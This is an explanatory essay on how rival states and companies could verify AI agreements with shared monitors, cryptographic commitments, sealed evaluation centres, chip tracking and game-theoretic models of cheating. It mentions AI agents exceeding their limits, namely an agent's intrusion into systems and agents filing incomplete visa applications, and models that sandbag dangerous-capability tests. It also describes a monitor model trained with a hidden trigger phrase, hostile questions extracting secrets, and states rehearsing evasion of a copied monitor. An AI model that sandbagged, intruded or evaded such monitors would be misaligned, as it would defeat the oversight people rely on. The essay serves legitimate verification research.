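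A stock exchange can halt trading because all its trades pass through one place, but no one has that power over the world's AI systems. A limit on total risk would also have to be divided among developers. If ten developers share a risk budget of 1% a year equally, each can have 0.1%, but an eleventh can join only if the others accept less or the total rises. Each developer will have reasons to claim a larger share. And a limit designed for sudden crashes would not be triggered by a slow loss of human influence. To detect that loss, Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have over the economy, culture and the state.

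### Missing information and bad incentives

To see which of these dangers a monitor could reduce, suppose everyone knew exactly what everyone else was doing.

| Danger | Would full information end it? | What else is needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cars with incompatible rules | Yes, given time to adjust | A shared convention |
| A race in which each side would stop if the other did | Probably | Confidence that the other side will stay stopped |
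| A race in which each side would rather win alone | Only if the game is likely to continue | Otherwise, penalties from outside |
| An attack divided among several models | Often, if developers pool what they see | A way to stop the attacker trying elsewhere |
| Collusive pricing | No, and it could get worse | Penalties or more competition |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No | Limits that bind competitors equally |
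| A reckless owner of a superintelligence | No | Someone able to stop the owner |

A monitor can do the most in the first two rows of the table. In the lower rows, it can supply evidence that might support a penalty or a law, but someone else has to impose it. The same is true when a state might break its promises later or attack because it expects to fall behind.

The two kinds of problem also overlap, because people often have a reason to hide information. Hammond and colleagues use the example of a second-hand car. The seller knows whether it is sound, but the buyer cannot trust the seller's word, so even a good car may go unsold. An independent inspection solves this. It also puts pressure on sellers of bad cars, because once inspections are cheap, buyers can reasonably suspect anyone who refuses one.

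A trusted monitor could do the same for AI developers. Careful developers would want to prove that they were careful, so refusing inspection would look suspicious. But a careful developer might refuse if it feared that the inspector would pass its secrets to a rival.

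## How could rival companies and states come to trust the same monitor?

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will build an AI able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon, and that a monitor will test both countries' models. If an American company builds the monitor, Chinese officials may suspect that it copies their secrets or overlooks American violations. American officials would have the same suspicions about a Chinese monitor. Rival companies face the same problem on a smaller scale.

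### What each side has to check

Before letting a monitor near its data, each side would want evidence that:

- the monitor applies the agreed specification and nothing else
- it has no hidden loyalty to its builder
- it leaks no secrets from the systems it inspects
- the copy that runs is the copy both sides approved.

The difficulty depends on whether the monitor is an ordinary program or an AI model.

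| Condition | Ordinary program | AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the specification | Both sides read the code | Both sides test it, but get no proof |
| No hidden loyalty | Both sides read the code | No reliable method yet |
| Leaks no secrets | Restrict what can leave | Restrict what can leave |
| Runs unaltered | Compare digital fingerprints | Compare digital fingerprints |

An AI model is not much worse than a program at meeting the last two conditions, because they depend on the machinery around the monitor. Ruling out hidden loyalty is the hardest condition for a model to meet. The model's builder could train it to approve any system whose files contain a secret phrase. A five-word phrase drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10²⁰ possibilities, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years.

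The two countries could get around this by each running its own monitor on the same data. If either monitor flagged a violation, people would investigate. A disloyal monitor could still make false accusations, but it could not hide a violation that the other side's monitor had caught. However, the two monitors might share blind spots, as most leading models seem to.

### Why software may be a better inspector than a person

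In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe how thirty American inspectors lived for thirteen years beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk. They watched every truck that left the gate, looking for a type of missile that the 1987 INF Treaty had banned. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

Harack prefers a program to a human inspector for this job because designers can make a program erase what it learns. A person who reads a rival's training code may learn how to build a better AI, and nobody can make that person forget it. The risk is smaller in missile inspections, where an inspector at a factory gate learns little about how to build a missile.

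Pay is another difficulty with human inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the salaries of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000–130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000–3 million. Good inspectors could therefore expect lucrative offers from the AI companies they inspect, or from those companies' competitors.

Even with monitoring software, people still have to inspect the building and the hardware, and they may have to decide unclear cases. Harack and colleagues think human inspectors are too great a security risk, and possibly too unreliable, for an agreement to rely on them alone. But countries could send them fairly quickly, and their findings would provide a separate check on the software.

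### How Harack's scheme works

Imagine that a Chinese laboratory trains a model in March and the United States wants to test it in June. Under Harack's scheme, they would go through these steps:

1. During training, hardware that both countries have inspected produces a *cryptographic commitment* to the code, the data and the finished model. This is a short string that identifies a file without revealing what is in it.
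2. The United States receives the commitments but not the files.
3. In June, the laboratory sends the files in encrypted form to a neutral data centre, which both countries helped to build and now guard together.
4. Computers in the centre recalculate the commitments. If they match those from March, the files are the same.
5. The centre runs the tests. Neither country can see the other's secrets.
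6. Only the result leaves the centre.

A common way to make a commitment is to add a random number to the file and run both through a function that produces a string of 256 ones and zeros, which serves as the commitment. Changing one character of the file gives an entirely different string, and the chance that a given other file would produce the same string is about one in 10⁷⁷. The random number prevents the Americans from testing a guess about a short secret by calculating its string and comparing it with the commitment.

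A matching commitment proves that a file hasn't changed, but not that the laboratory made commitments for all its work. Both countries would therefore have to keep monitoring the hardware after the first inspection. Separately, they would need to count chips and detect hidden sites to find machines outside the scheme.

Harack and colleagues describe two ways to make the commitments. The quicker one uses *confidential computing*, a feature of some existing AI chips that lets them process data in a sealed area and certify which program they ran. Its designers had commercial customers in mind, and Harack warns that it might not withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He therefore considers it good enough for ordinary commercial models but not for state secrets.

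The alternative is to put new devices in the network cables to make cryptographic commitments to all the traffic. These devices can be much simpler than AI chips, so rival countries could manufacture them together in older factories. Harack and colleagues think this might take only a few months of focused work, but say the cost and difficulty of using the devices at scale are unknown. A country that ran both systems would have two independent sources of evidence.

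The Americans could check a random sample of the laboratory's work instead of testing everything. If 1% of the work broke the rules, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, whatever the size of the data centre. But random checks are poor at finding a single forbidden training run among a million harmless jobs, and the calculation assumes that the monitor recognises every violation it examines.

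Test results can also leak secrets. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can pick out one item from a million, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A country could therefore disguise espionage as a series of tests. The inspected side would want to approve each test or limit the number of tests, but the inspecting side has good reasons to keep its tests secret.

Harack and colleagues conclude that countries cannot yet verify compliance with rules about computing in data centres, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices, where inspection would be politically very difficult. No one has yet built a neutral data centre, and they list a realistic plan for one as future research.

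### Letting a model do the judging

Some rules, such as a limit on what a model may know about biological weapons, require judgement, so the tests in the neutral centre might need an AI to assess the model's answers.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "trusted capable model environment", a sealed system in which a model acts as a neutral third party. The two sides first agree on the model, its instructions, what may go in and what may come out. For example, a regulator might want to know whether a company stores its customers' data safely. The model would read the company's code and database but could answer only YES or NO.

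The model must be trustworthy and good enough at the task, and it must keep no memory of earlier cases. Information must flow only along fixed paths that both sides can verify. In one imagined design, engineers build the model into a chip and compare an X-ray-type image of the chip with its blueprints. They use memory that they can reliably erase and enclose the machine in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

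Cryptographers can often prove that their methods are secure, given assumptions about which mathematical problems are hard. Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that their own guarantees are weaker, because a model may misunderstand a question or make a mistake. When they asked Gemini 1.5 Flash whether the colouring of a network followed a simple rule, it was right only 35% of the time. It did better when it wrote code to check the colouring. Newer models are far more capable, but the test still suggests that a monitor should use ordinary code wherever a question has an exact answer.

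In September, Duddu and He (2026) published *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, which describes what they call the first implementation of such an environment. They used three small open models, each with 7–9 billion parameters, on a single Nvidia H100 chip. In one task, the model had to answer questions about a private document without revealing the names, places and dates marked as secret.

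A sealed-in model could still reveal secrets in its answers when asked a clever question. Across three tasks, hostile questions extracted secrets from the unprotected models 49–100% of the time. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and added a monitor that read every answer and sent suspicious ones to be rewritten. Leaks fell to 4% or less for hostile questions, and to 5% or less for questions that asked for a secret indirectly, such as by having the model spell it.

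The protection made the system slower but still usable:

| Step | Time or cost |
|---|---|
| Answering a question about a document | 1.9–3.2 seconds |
| Checking the answer for leaks | 8.6 seconds |
| Rewriting it, if necessary | 29.4 seconds |
| Certifying which model ran on which data | Less than 0.2% extra time |
| Loss of accuracy on unrelated questions | Up to 5.3 percentage points |

For comparison, Duddu and He cite a cryptographic method under which a model of similar size takes about five minutes to produce each word or part of a word.

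A 5% leak rate would be far too high for state secrets. If each answer independently had a 5% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers would be more than 99%. The models in the experiment could write whole sentences, so limiting the model to YES or NO would help a great deal.

The true leak rate may also have been higher. Duddu and He used an automatic tool to identify the secrets, so leaks of anything it missed didn't count. The judge they used to detect paraphrased secrets was another copy of Qwen3-8B, the same model that served as the monitor. If Qwen3-8B fails to recognise some paraphrased secrets, the monitor would let them through and the judge wouldn't count them.

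For rival states, the bigger obstacle may be having to trust the chip makers. The certificates in the experiment depend on secret keys in Intel and Nvidia hardware. A Chinese ministry would have to believe that neither company could forge a certificate, even under pressure from the US government. Duddu and He also leave out most attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

Each side could install its own computer in the sealed room to reduce its dependence on shared chips. Both computers would receive the same data over optical cables, perform the same calculation and compare answers. Each side would then need to trust only its own chips for the calculation, though it would still have to make sure the other side's computer could not secretly send data out.

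### Trials with real organisations

In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined tried out a sealed evaluation with staff from Anthropic and the UK's AISI. According to *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, each organisation uploaded its material along with a similar-looking fake. A researcher used the fakes to write the test, and both organisations reviewed and signed the code. An H100 chip then ran the code on the real material in a sealed area, and the system sent the results to the researcher and erased the rest.

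The "real" material was public. GPT-2, an old model, stood in for Anthropic's models, and five rows from a biology dataset stood in for AISI's tests. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, of which the transfer and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds. Nearly all the rest was spent writing the test and agreeing to run it, even with everyone on the same call. At that rate, agreeing on 300 separate tests a day would take about 134 hours of meetings, so a treaty would need tests that both sides could approve once and reuse many times.

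Harack writes that companies and oversight bodies could already use this approach at scale. Trask and colleagues are more cautious. They say a large cluster of chips could leak information through the timing of messages between chips, a problem researchers still have to solve. The researcher could also see the model's design, which a company would normally want to hide.

A later trial came closer to real conditions. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two outside organisations, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or answers. OpenMined acknowledges that the 2024 trial had not reached this milestone, because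 it protected nothing confidential.

This is good evidence that a company and a foreign government body can test a model without exchanging secrets. But Singapore and Google are not enemies, and the test ran on Google's own cloud. In principle, the sealed chips mean it doesn't matter who owns the cloud, though a hostile government would probably still want to inspect the data centre.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, is working with OpenMined on AI evaluations that protect both developers' models and other people's data. The work is meant to inform voluntary standards.

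### Could a state study for the exam?

A state under inspection would have several advantages over the monitor. It would probably know the monitor's design, and perhaps have a full copy, because it would not have accepted the monitor otherwise. It would also control the systems that the monitor inspects. If it passed the inspection, outsiders might never see the evidence.

A state with a copy of the monitor could practise evading it in private. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of violations, and the state tries different ways of disguising a forbidden model until one gets through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Shumailov and colleagues also raise this problem, noting that adversaries could attack an open model offline but that a closed one is hard to certify fully.

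Harack proposes keeping the tests secret. If the inspected state knows the questions in advance, it can "teach to the test", and a dangerous model may pass. Some questions must be secret anyway, because a good test for knowledge of biological weapons contains some of that knowledge. The scheme would let the inspecting side bring such questions into the neutral centre without showing them to the other side.

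But a secret test could have a hidden purpose, such as finding out what a military model knows about submarines. Harack and colleagues suggest making the infrastructure public and keeping only the content of the tests secret. They also want researchers to develop "meta-evaluations", which would check whether a private test does what its owner claims. They accept that these may never be perfect.

If the laboratory has to commit to its model before the two sides choose the tests, it can't adjust the model to suit those tests. The two sides could also draw the monitor at random from a large approved set. If they kept the files in the neutral centre for several years, a state that fooled the first monitor would still risk being caught when a better one re-examined the files.

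None of this prevents *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Harack and colleagues list it among the open-ended challenges. They expect countries to combine several imperfect methods, including satellite images and intelligence gathering, so that a violator would have to evade all of them at once.

Rivals could most easily trust a monitor to enforce rules that ordinary code can check. A correct program will calculate how much computing a training run used from the records, whatever a state claims, although the state may try to falsify those records. A state would have much more room for deception under a rule about dangerous knowledge. Rivals would therefore do well to start with rules about quantities such as computing, even if these are only rough measures of the dangers they fear.

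### Whom have rivals accepted as inspectors?

Uppsala University keeps a database of arms-control agreements that records who inspects. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examined 99 arrangements for verifying compliance. In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 arrangements (95%). In agreements between more than two parties, they did so in 53% of arrangements, and international bodies inspected in the rest.

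The number of countries involved probably explains much of the difference. Two countries need only one reciprocal arrangement, but 190 countries all inspecting each other would need 17,955. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that other countries find it harder to dismiss a neutral body's findings as politically motivated.

This matters most in a *challenge inspection*, which one party demands because it thinks another has broken the rules. International bodies were the inspectors in 9 of the 13 arrangements for such checks, but in only 21% of all arrangements. Thirteen is a small sample, and the pattern may arise partly because challenge inspections are more common in large treaties. The database also contains little information about how well these inspections worked. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that countries have tended not to demand one when the suspect had a powerful ally.

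One proposal is for a new international AI organisation whose inspections would start automatically when its sensors detected unusual computing activity, so that no country had to make an accusation. Chennery and colleagues would start with agreements in which governments oversee AI laboratories, while preparing for an international inspectorate.

History suggests that an agreement between the United States and China alone would rely on each inspecting the other. They could do this in a jointly guarded data centre with a monitor from each country. An agreement with many members would more likely need a common monitor run by a neutral body, and every member would have to trust that body as well as the software.

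States have accepted intrusive inspections before. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Nearly all countries have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities. Revealing a data centre's address seems a modest concession by comparison, though letting a rival test what is inside is a larger one.

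Baker also found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The superpowers allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before inspections of the more important long-range ones. This is a reason to start with a limited AI monitor, even one with obvious gaps, so that governments can learn that inspection doesn't ruin them.

The recent record is less encouraging. Wan, Tefera and colleagues found in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* that nearly 40% of 128 arms-control agreements had no oversight. Countries concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues think rivals set up lasting inspections when they had a great deal to lose from secret cheating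 and no other way to detect it. Better monitors would make inspection easier, but they would not create the political will to accept it.

### What rivals have accepted so far

AI companies have started to give outside evaluators more access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint risk assessment run by METR in early 2026. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies gave METR more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than outside evaluators had received before. METR ran a second round from August to October.

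Some evaluators now work inside a company for weeks. Employees of METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring and found flaws in it. METR also reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report in October and November.

These arrangements show that competitors can accept the same inspector. But the inspectors are people the companies invited, and the companies decide what they see. The arrangements also don't extend across national borders. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a June 2025 evaluation of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, which METR did without their developers' involvement.

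The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 would add more checks within each company, but none that give a competitor or a foreign government a role. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists the accord's four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that tests the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee that reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

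In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. It has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that after the Force's first meeting, its chair, Jay Clayton, said it had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the accord. The Force also asked the president's science advisers to examine several risks, including how to control models and hold people accountable for them.

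Some of this may become compulsory. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reports. Clayton's example was a test in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website. The Federal Trade Commission is also investigating several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects it to make executives testify and companies hand over documents. These measures would give the US government more power over American companies, but they would not help China trust those companies.

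The main result between the two countries so far is the channel for AI incidents that they agreed to set up in September. One government can use such a channel to tell the other that an intrusion was an accident, but the other still has to decide whether to believe it.

Cryptographic commitments could help long before anyone builds a neutral data centre. Suppose American companies regularly sent China cryptographic commitments to their most capable agents' logs. If an agent later broke into a Chinese hospital's systems, the company could release the relevant log, and China could check that nobody had rewritten it after the attack. The log might still be incomplete, or false from the start. But China would have more evidence than a phone call could provide, and the United States would have revealed nothing about the unreleased logs.

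## Would a violation be seen in time, and would anyone act on it?

Even a monitor that both countries trust can't check a data centre that one of them keeps secret. Inspectors would have to check the computers a country declares and find any it hides.

### Checking what a country declares

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide the job into four questions:

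- Did the declared computing happen as the country says it did?
- Did it follow the rules?
- Did the declared data centres do anything else?
- Does the country have other data centres, or large scattered collections of chips?

A cheat only has to get past one of these checks, so the whole scheme is roughly as good as the weakest of them.

Inspectors can answer the third question by accounting for chip-hours. A data centre with 10,000 chips can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can account for 7 million of them, at most 200,000 remain for secret work, the equivalent of about 280 chips running all month. Over a year, such gaps would add up to ten days of the whole data centre's work.

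Baker and colleagues describe six sources of evidence. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices on the network cables between them, and sensors that measure things like power use. The others are whistleblowers, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work. A full version of any one could in principle verify an agreement by itself, so a state that defeated one could still be caught by the others.

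Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start almost at once, but nobody knows how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

Money is probably not the main obstacle. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, put the cost of the first verification hardware at a few billion dollars, plus perhaps 0.1–1% of the price of each new data centre.

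### Finding what it hides

Tracking AI chips may be easier than searching for the buildings that house them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends this approach because only a few factories make advanced AI chips, while a state could spread its secret computing over many sites that work together as one. Scher and Thiergart both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours halting the development of superintelligence.

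There are two proposed ways to track AI chips. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology, but inspectors would need access to the sites. Alternatively, each chip could prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The weak point is the secret key that the chip uses to sign its answers. A state that extracted the key could have another machine answer from the approved site while the chip was used elsewhere.

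Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding them by combining sales records, compulsory reporting, power consumption, intelligence and short-notice inspections. The most specific estimate, from Kokotajlo's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, is that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote parts of the group's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), reports this figure in his post *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Nobody has tested the estimate, and smuggled chips may have left no records.

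A secret project also needs people. If it employed 200 people, and each had an independent 1% chance of informing on it in a given year, there would be about an 87% chance that at least one did. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests paying informers, as the US financial regulator does, and offering them and their families asylum. But he also expects AI systems to take over much of the research. If a project then needed only 20 people, the chance of an informer would fall to about 18%.

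### What escapes

These checks are designed for large projects. Baker and colleagues consider only computing that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months, because stricter checks would apply to small businesses and even homes. They acknowledge that a dangerous model may need less computing than this once it exists.

The MIRI proposal would set a much lower limit, banning training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for its R1 model. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At typical efficiency, they would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ calculations, so a single small cluster is not much of a threat with present methods.

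A thousand such clusters would have 16,000 chips, which may be enough to train a leading model if the training can be split between them over the internet. Scher and Thiergart's most practical remedy is to limit the connections between groups of chips. A group could still send text to its users, but not the far larger amounts of data that joint training requires. This would work at sites that inspectors can visit. For other sites, governments might have to ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic.

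Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The MIRI proposal would let anyone own the equivalent of 16 without inspection. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually need more chips to find out which ones work at scale. Still, a small group could make real progress without exceeding the chip limit, which is why MIRI also wants to restrict some kinds of research.

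Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are hard to monitor for another reason. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a company may need 10,000–100,000 chips to train a leading model but only a few to run it. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Once thousands of people have downloaded a dangerous model, monitoring its use through chips would require tracking almost every machine that can run it.

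### How long would a breakout take?

A *breakout* is a secret or sudden violation that gives the violator a decisive lead before others can respond. Whether a hidden 1.5% of the chips is dangerous depends on how long the violator would need to gain that lead.

Suppose training a dangerous model takes three months on 10% of the world's chips. On a hidden 1.5% of the world's chips, the same work would take 3 × 10 / 1.5 = 20 months. But Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If the secret project can adopt every improvement as it appears, it will finish much sooner.

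The 1.5% estimate is a share of each country's own chips, so a country that owned a fifth of the world's chips and hid 1.5% of them would be hiding only 0.3% of the world total.

| Hidden share of the world's chips | No progress in algorithms | Threefold a year | Sixtyfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 20 months | 11 months | 6 months |
| 0.3% | 100 months | 25 months | 10 months |

The size of the training run is invented, and algorithms would presumably improve more slowly under an agreement that restricted research. Even so, the range is too wide for anyone to choose a safe inspection schedule from the number of hidden chips alone.

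A shorter breakout also gives inspectors fewer chances to discover the project. If they have a 5% chance each month, they will catch it in about 64% of cases over 20 months, but only about 26% over six months.

Alexander reports a much more reassuring figure from the AI Futures Project, which calculates that a project on the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Training one dangerous model may take a year or two, but overtaking rivals who are still developing AI legally on the other 98.5% would take much longer. This estimate is therefore more relevant to a race for superiority, while the table is more relevant to a single catastrophic misuse. The group's researchers had different intuitions about secret projects and consider their estimate very uncertain.

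### Why an agreement might run out

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan (November 2026), models how long a pause in AI development could last. In the model, two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind, agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. Each could cheat by secretly resuming development.

If the follower cheated on the first day, it would take 12 months to reach the leader's level. This is longer than its six-month lag because it gets most of its progress from the leader's ideas, and it has fewer of them left to use as the gap closes. The leader therefore has 12 months, the *response window*, to discover the violation and restart its own programme before the follower overtakes it.

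The window shrinks during the pause even if nobody cheats. Both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months in the example, so a follower that starts cheating later has more to use. The window is 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two.

To find out when cheating pays, Gan gives each outcome a value for a country:

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances, and the other side doesn't find out in time | 3.2 |
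| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other side advances | 0.6 |

If the other side discovers the cheating in time, it restarts and both countries are in a race. If the chance of this is *q*, cheating is worth 3.2(1 − *q*) + 1.0*q*. This is less than 2.5, the value of keeping the agreement, when *q* is above about 32%.

Monitoring produces discoveries at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one discovery within a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*^(−*mw*), so deterrence requires

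*m* ≥ 0.383 / *w*

With a 12-month window, this works out at about one discovery every 31 months, which is surprisingly lax. But monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m* points, and neither will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 points it gains by pausing instead of racing. That limits *m* to about 0.056. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating and still be worthwhile for both countries only while the window is longer than 6.9 months, which stops being true at month 18.9 of the pause.

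The date moves a lot when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
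| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |

Joint safety research helps by making the pause safer, and so more valuable to keep. With cheaper monitoring, the pause holds until month 31.8 even without safety research. Gan's game stops there because too little of the pause is left for a cheat to catch up before the scheduled restart.

A two-month delay in responding to a violation shortens the agreement by eight months, and in 2026 OpenAI took about two months to document an intrusion by one of its own agents. A monitor that enforced the rules by itself could respond faster, but both countries would have to trust it with that power.

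Gan says the dates are illustrations. He chose the outcome values and the monitoring cost himself, and he fixed the leader's window for cheating at 12 months. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, cooperation may end at month 12.4. He also assumes that being overtaken is decisive. In his simulation, a leader that let the follower overtake it would still reach the final level of AI first after the scheduled restart, so being overtaken would be decisive only if the follower used its brief lead for something, such as an attack.

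In the example, there are also no false accusations. If monitoring produced one every five years on average, the chance of at least one during a 36-month pause would be about 45%, and the accuser might restart the race over a violation that never happened.

Stopping a violation takes much more monitoring than deterring one, and this is the most important limit for preventing catastrophe. With just enough monitoring to make cheating unprofitable on the first day, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the countries would need about six times as much monitoring, which would take 5.2 points from each of them under an agreement worth 1.5 points. Gan's pause is therefore fairly safe against a government that shares his estimate of the odds, but much less safe against one that is reckless or has misjudged them.

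### Would anyone respond?

In 1989 a US government assessment of a nuclear arms treaty separated three tasks: collecting information, deciding whether a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan cites the assessment as a model for AI. Governments could easily manage to collect the information but fail at the other two tasks.

The evidence may be ambiguous. For such cases, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for an explanation to a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, a temporary halt at the suspect data centre and finally partial penalties. This is sensible, but every step uses up part of the response window, and a cheat who needs six more months has an incentive to answer questions slowly.

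Even when a violation is obvious, it may be hard to tell who is responsible. If a company in China broke the rules, American officials would want to know whether the Chinese government was behind it. Baker and colleagues propose requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government would then look less complicit if it reported a violation promptly than if it kept quiet.

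Their list of responses to a serious violation runs from abandoning the agreement through sanctions and export controls to cyberattacks and bombing. All of these also hurt the country that uses them. In Gan's example, the threat to restart is believable because racing has a higher payoff (1.0) than waiting while the other side advances (0.6). But in his simulation of AI development, racing leads to catastrophe 80% of the time. When he puts that figure into the game, the leader would rather keep waiting, so its threat is not believable and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation then lasts until month 10.4.

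Fear of AI makes governments more willing to sign an agreement, but it also makes them less willing to answer a violation by racing. To hold the agreement together, they would need some other punishment.

### When better information leads to war

Another danger, besides punishment, is that a country may attack a rival that has broken no rule. The political scientist James Fearon explained in a 1995 article how this can happen even if both sides are rational and know all the facts.

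Suppose countries A and B share something worth 100 points this year and another 100 next year. If A attacks now, it has a 70% chance of winning everything for both years, and the war costs each side 20. War is therefore worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120 to A and 40 to B. Peace leaves the full 200 to divide, so both would prefer a deal that gave A 130 and B 70 to war.

Now suppose B will have much more powerful AI next year, which will cut A's chance of winning a war to 20%. An attack next year would be worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = 0 to A, so B would have no reason to give A anything. If A stays at peace, it can get at most this year's 100. The deal also required B to give it 30 next year, and B has no way to make that promise believable, which is called a *commitment problem*. A therefore attacks now, although both would have preferred the deal.

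A monitor can make an attack more or less likely. Suppose attacking is worth 120 to A, while peace is worth 140 if B is not about to pull ahead and 100 if it is. If A thinks the chance that B will pull ahead is *p*, then peace is worth 140 − 40*p* on average, and A attacks if *p* is above one half.

- If A puts the chance at 60%, it attacks. A perfect monitor would prevent the war in the 40% of cases where A's fear was groundless.
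- If A puts the chance at 30%, it stays at peace. A perfect monitor would start a war in the 30% of cases where B really was about to pull ahead.

Better monitoring calms a country that was too afraid and alarms one that was not afraid enough. At present, people who think a superintelligence would be decisive probably lean toward too much fear, and most officials toward too little.

The solution is to stop the shift in power as well as report it. If an agreement holds both countries' AI at the same level, or keeps the gap between them constant, an honest report contains nothing alarming. Gan's model shows why even that may not be enough. During the pause in his model, the visible gap stays the same, but the growing stock of chips makes a sudden change easier every month. A rival that watched only the AI systems would miss this, and one that watched the chips might be tempted to act while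 it still could. Limiting the growth of computing power as well would reduce that temptation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states can already deter one another from seeking AI dominance, even without a treaty. If one state tried, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with cyberattacks that quietly ruined a training run and, if those failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try. The paper calls this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

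This kind of deterrence solves the problem of the empty threat, because a state that fears a race can attack the other side's computers instead of speeding up its own work. But it relies on each state's spies to notice a project in time and correctly judge how close it is to success. A monitor could help with both, but it would also supply a list of targets. Baker and colleagues acknowledge this risk, which the superpowers also took when they disclosed their nuclear bases.

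Plan A keeps the threat of destruction but makes it part of an agreement. As Alexander describes it, the two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips and locate the existing ones. They then move nearly all of the existing chips to data centres that the other side can audit, using monitoring technology that might be ready in one or two years. AI development continues under a limit on capability that both countries raise at the same time. In the mid-2030s they pause, when AIs are about as capable as the best human experts. Those AIs spend several years working on how to make superintelligence safe, and the two countries don't allow it until about 2040.

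If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built under it. According to a critical post, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, either side can do this only if it is willing to lose its own in return.

| | Sabotage without an agreement | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| How rivals learn of a violation | Mostly by spying | Audits and chip tracking, backed by spying |
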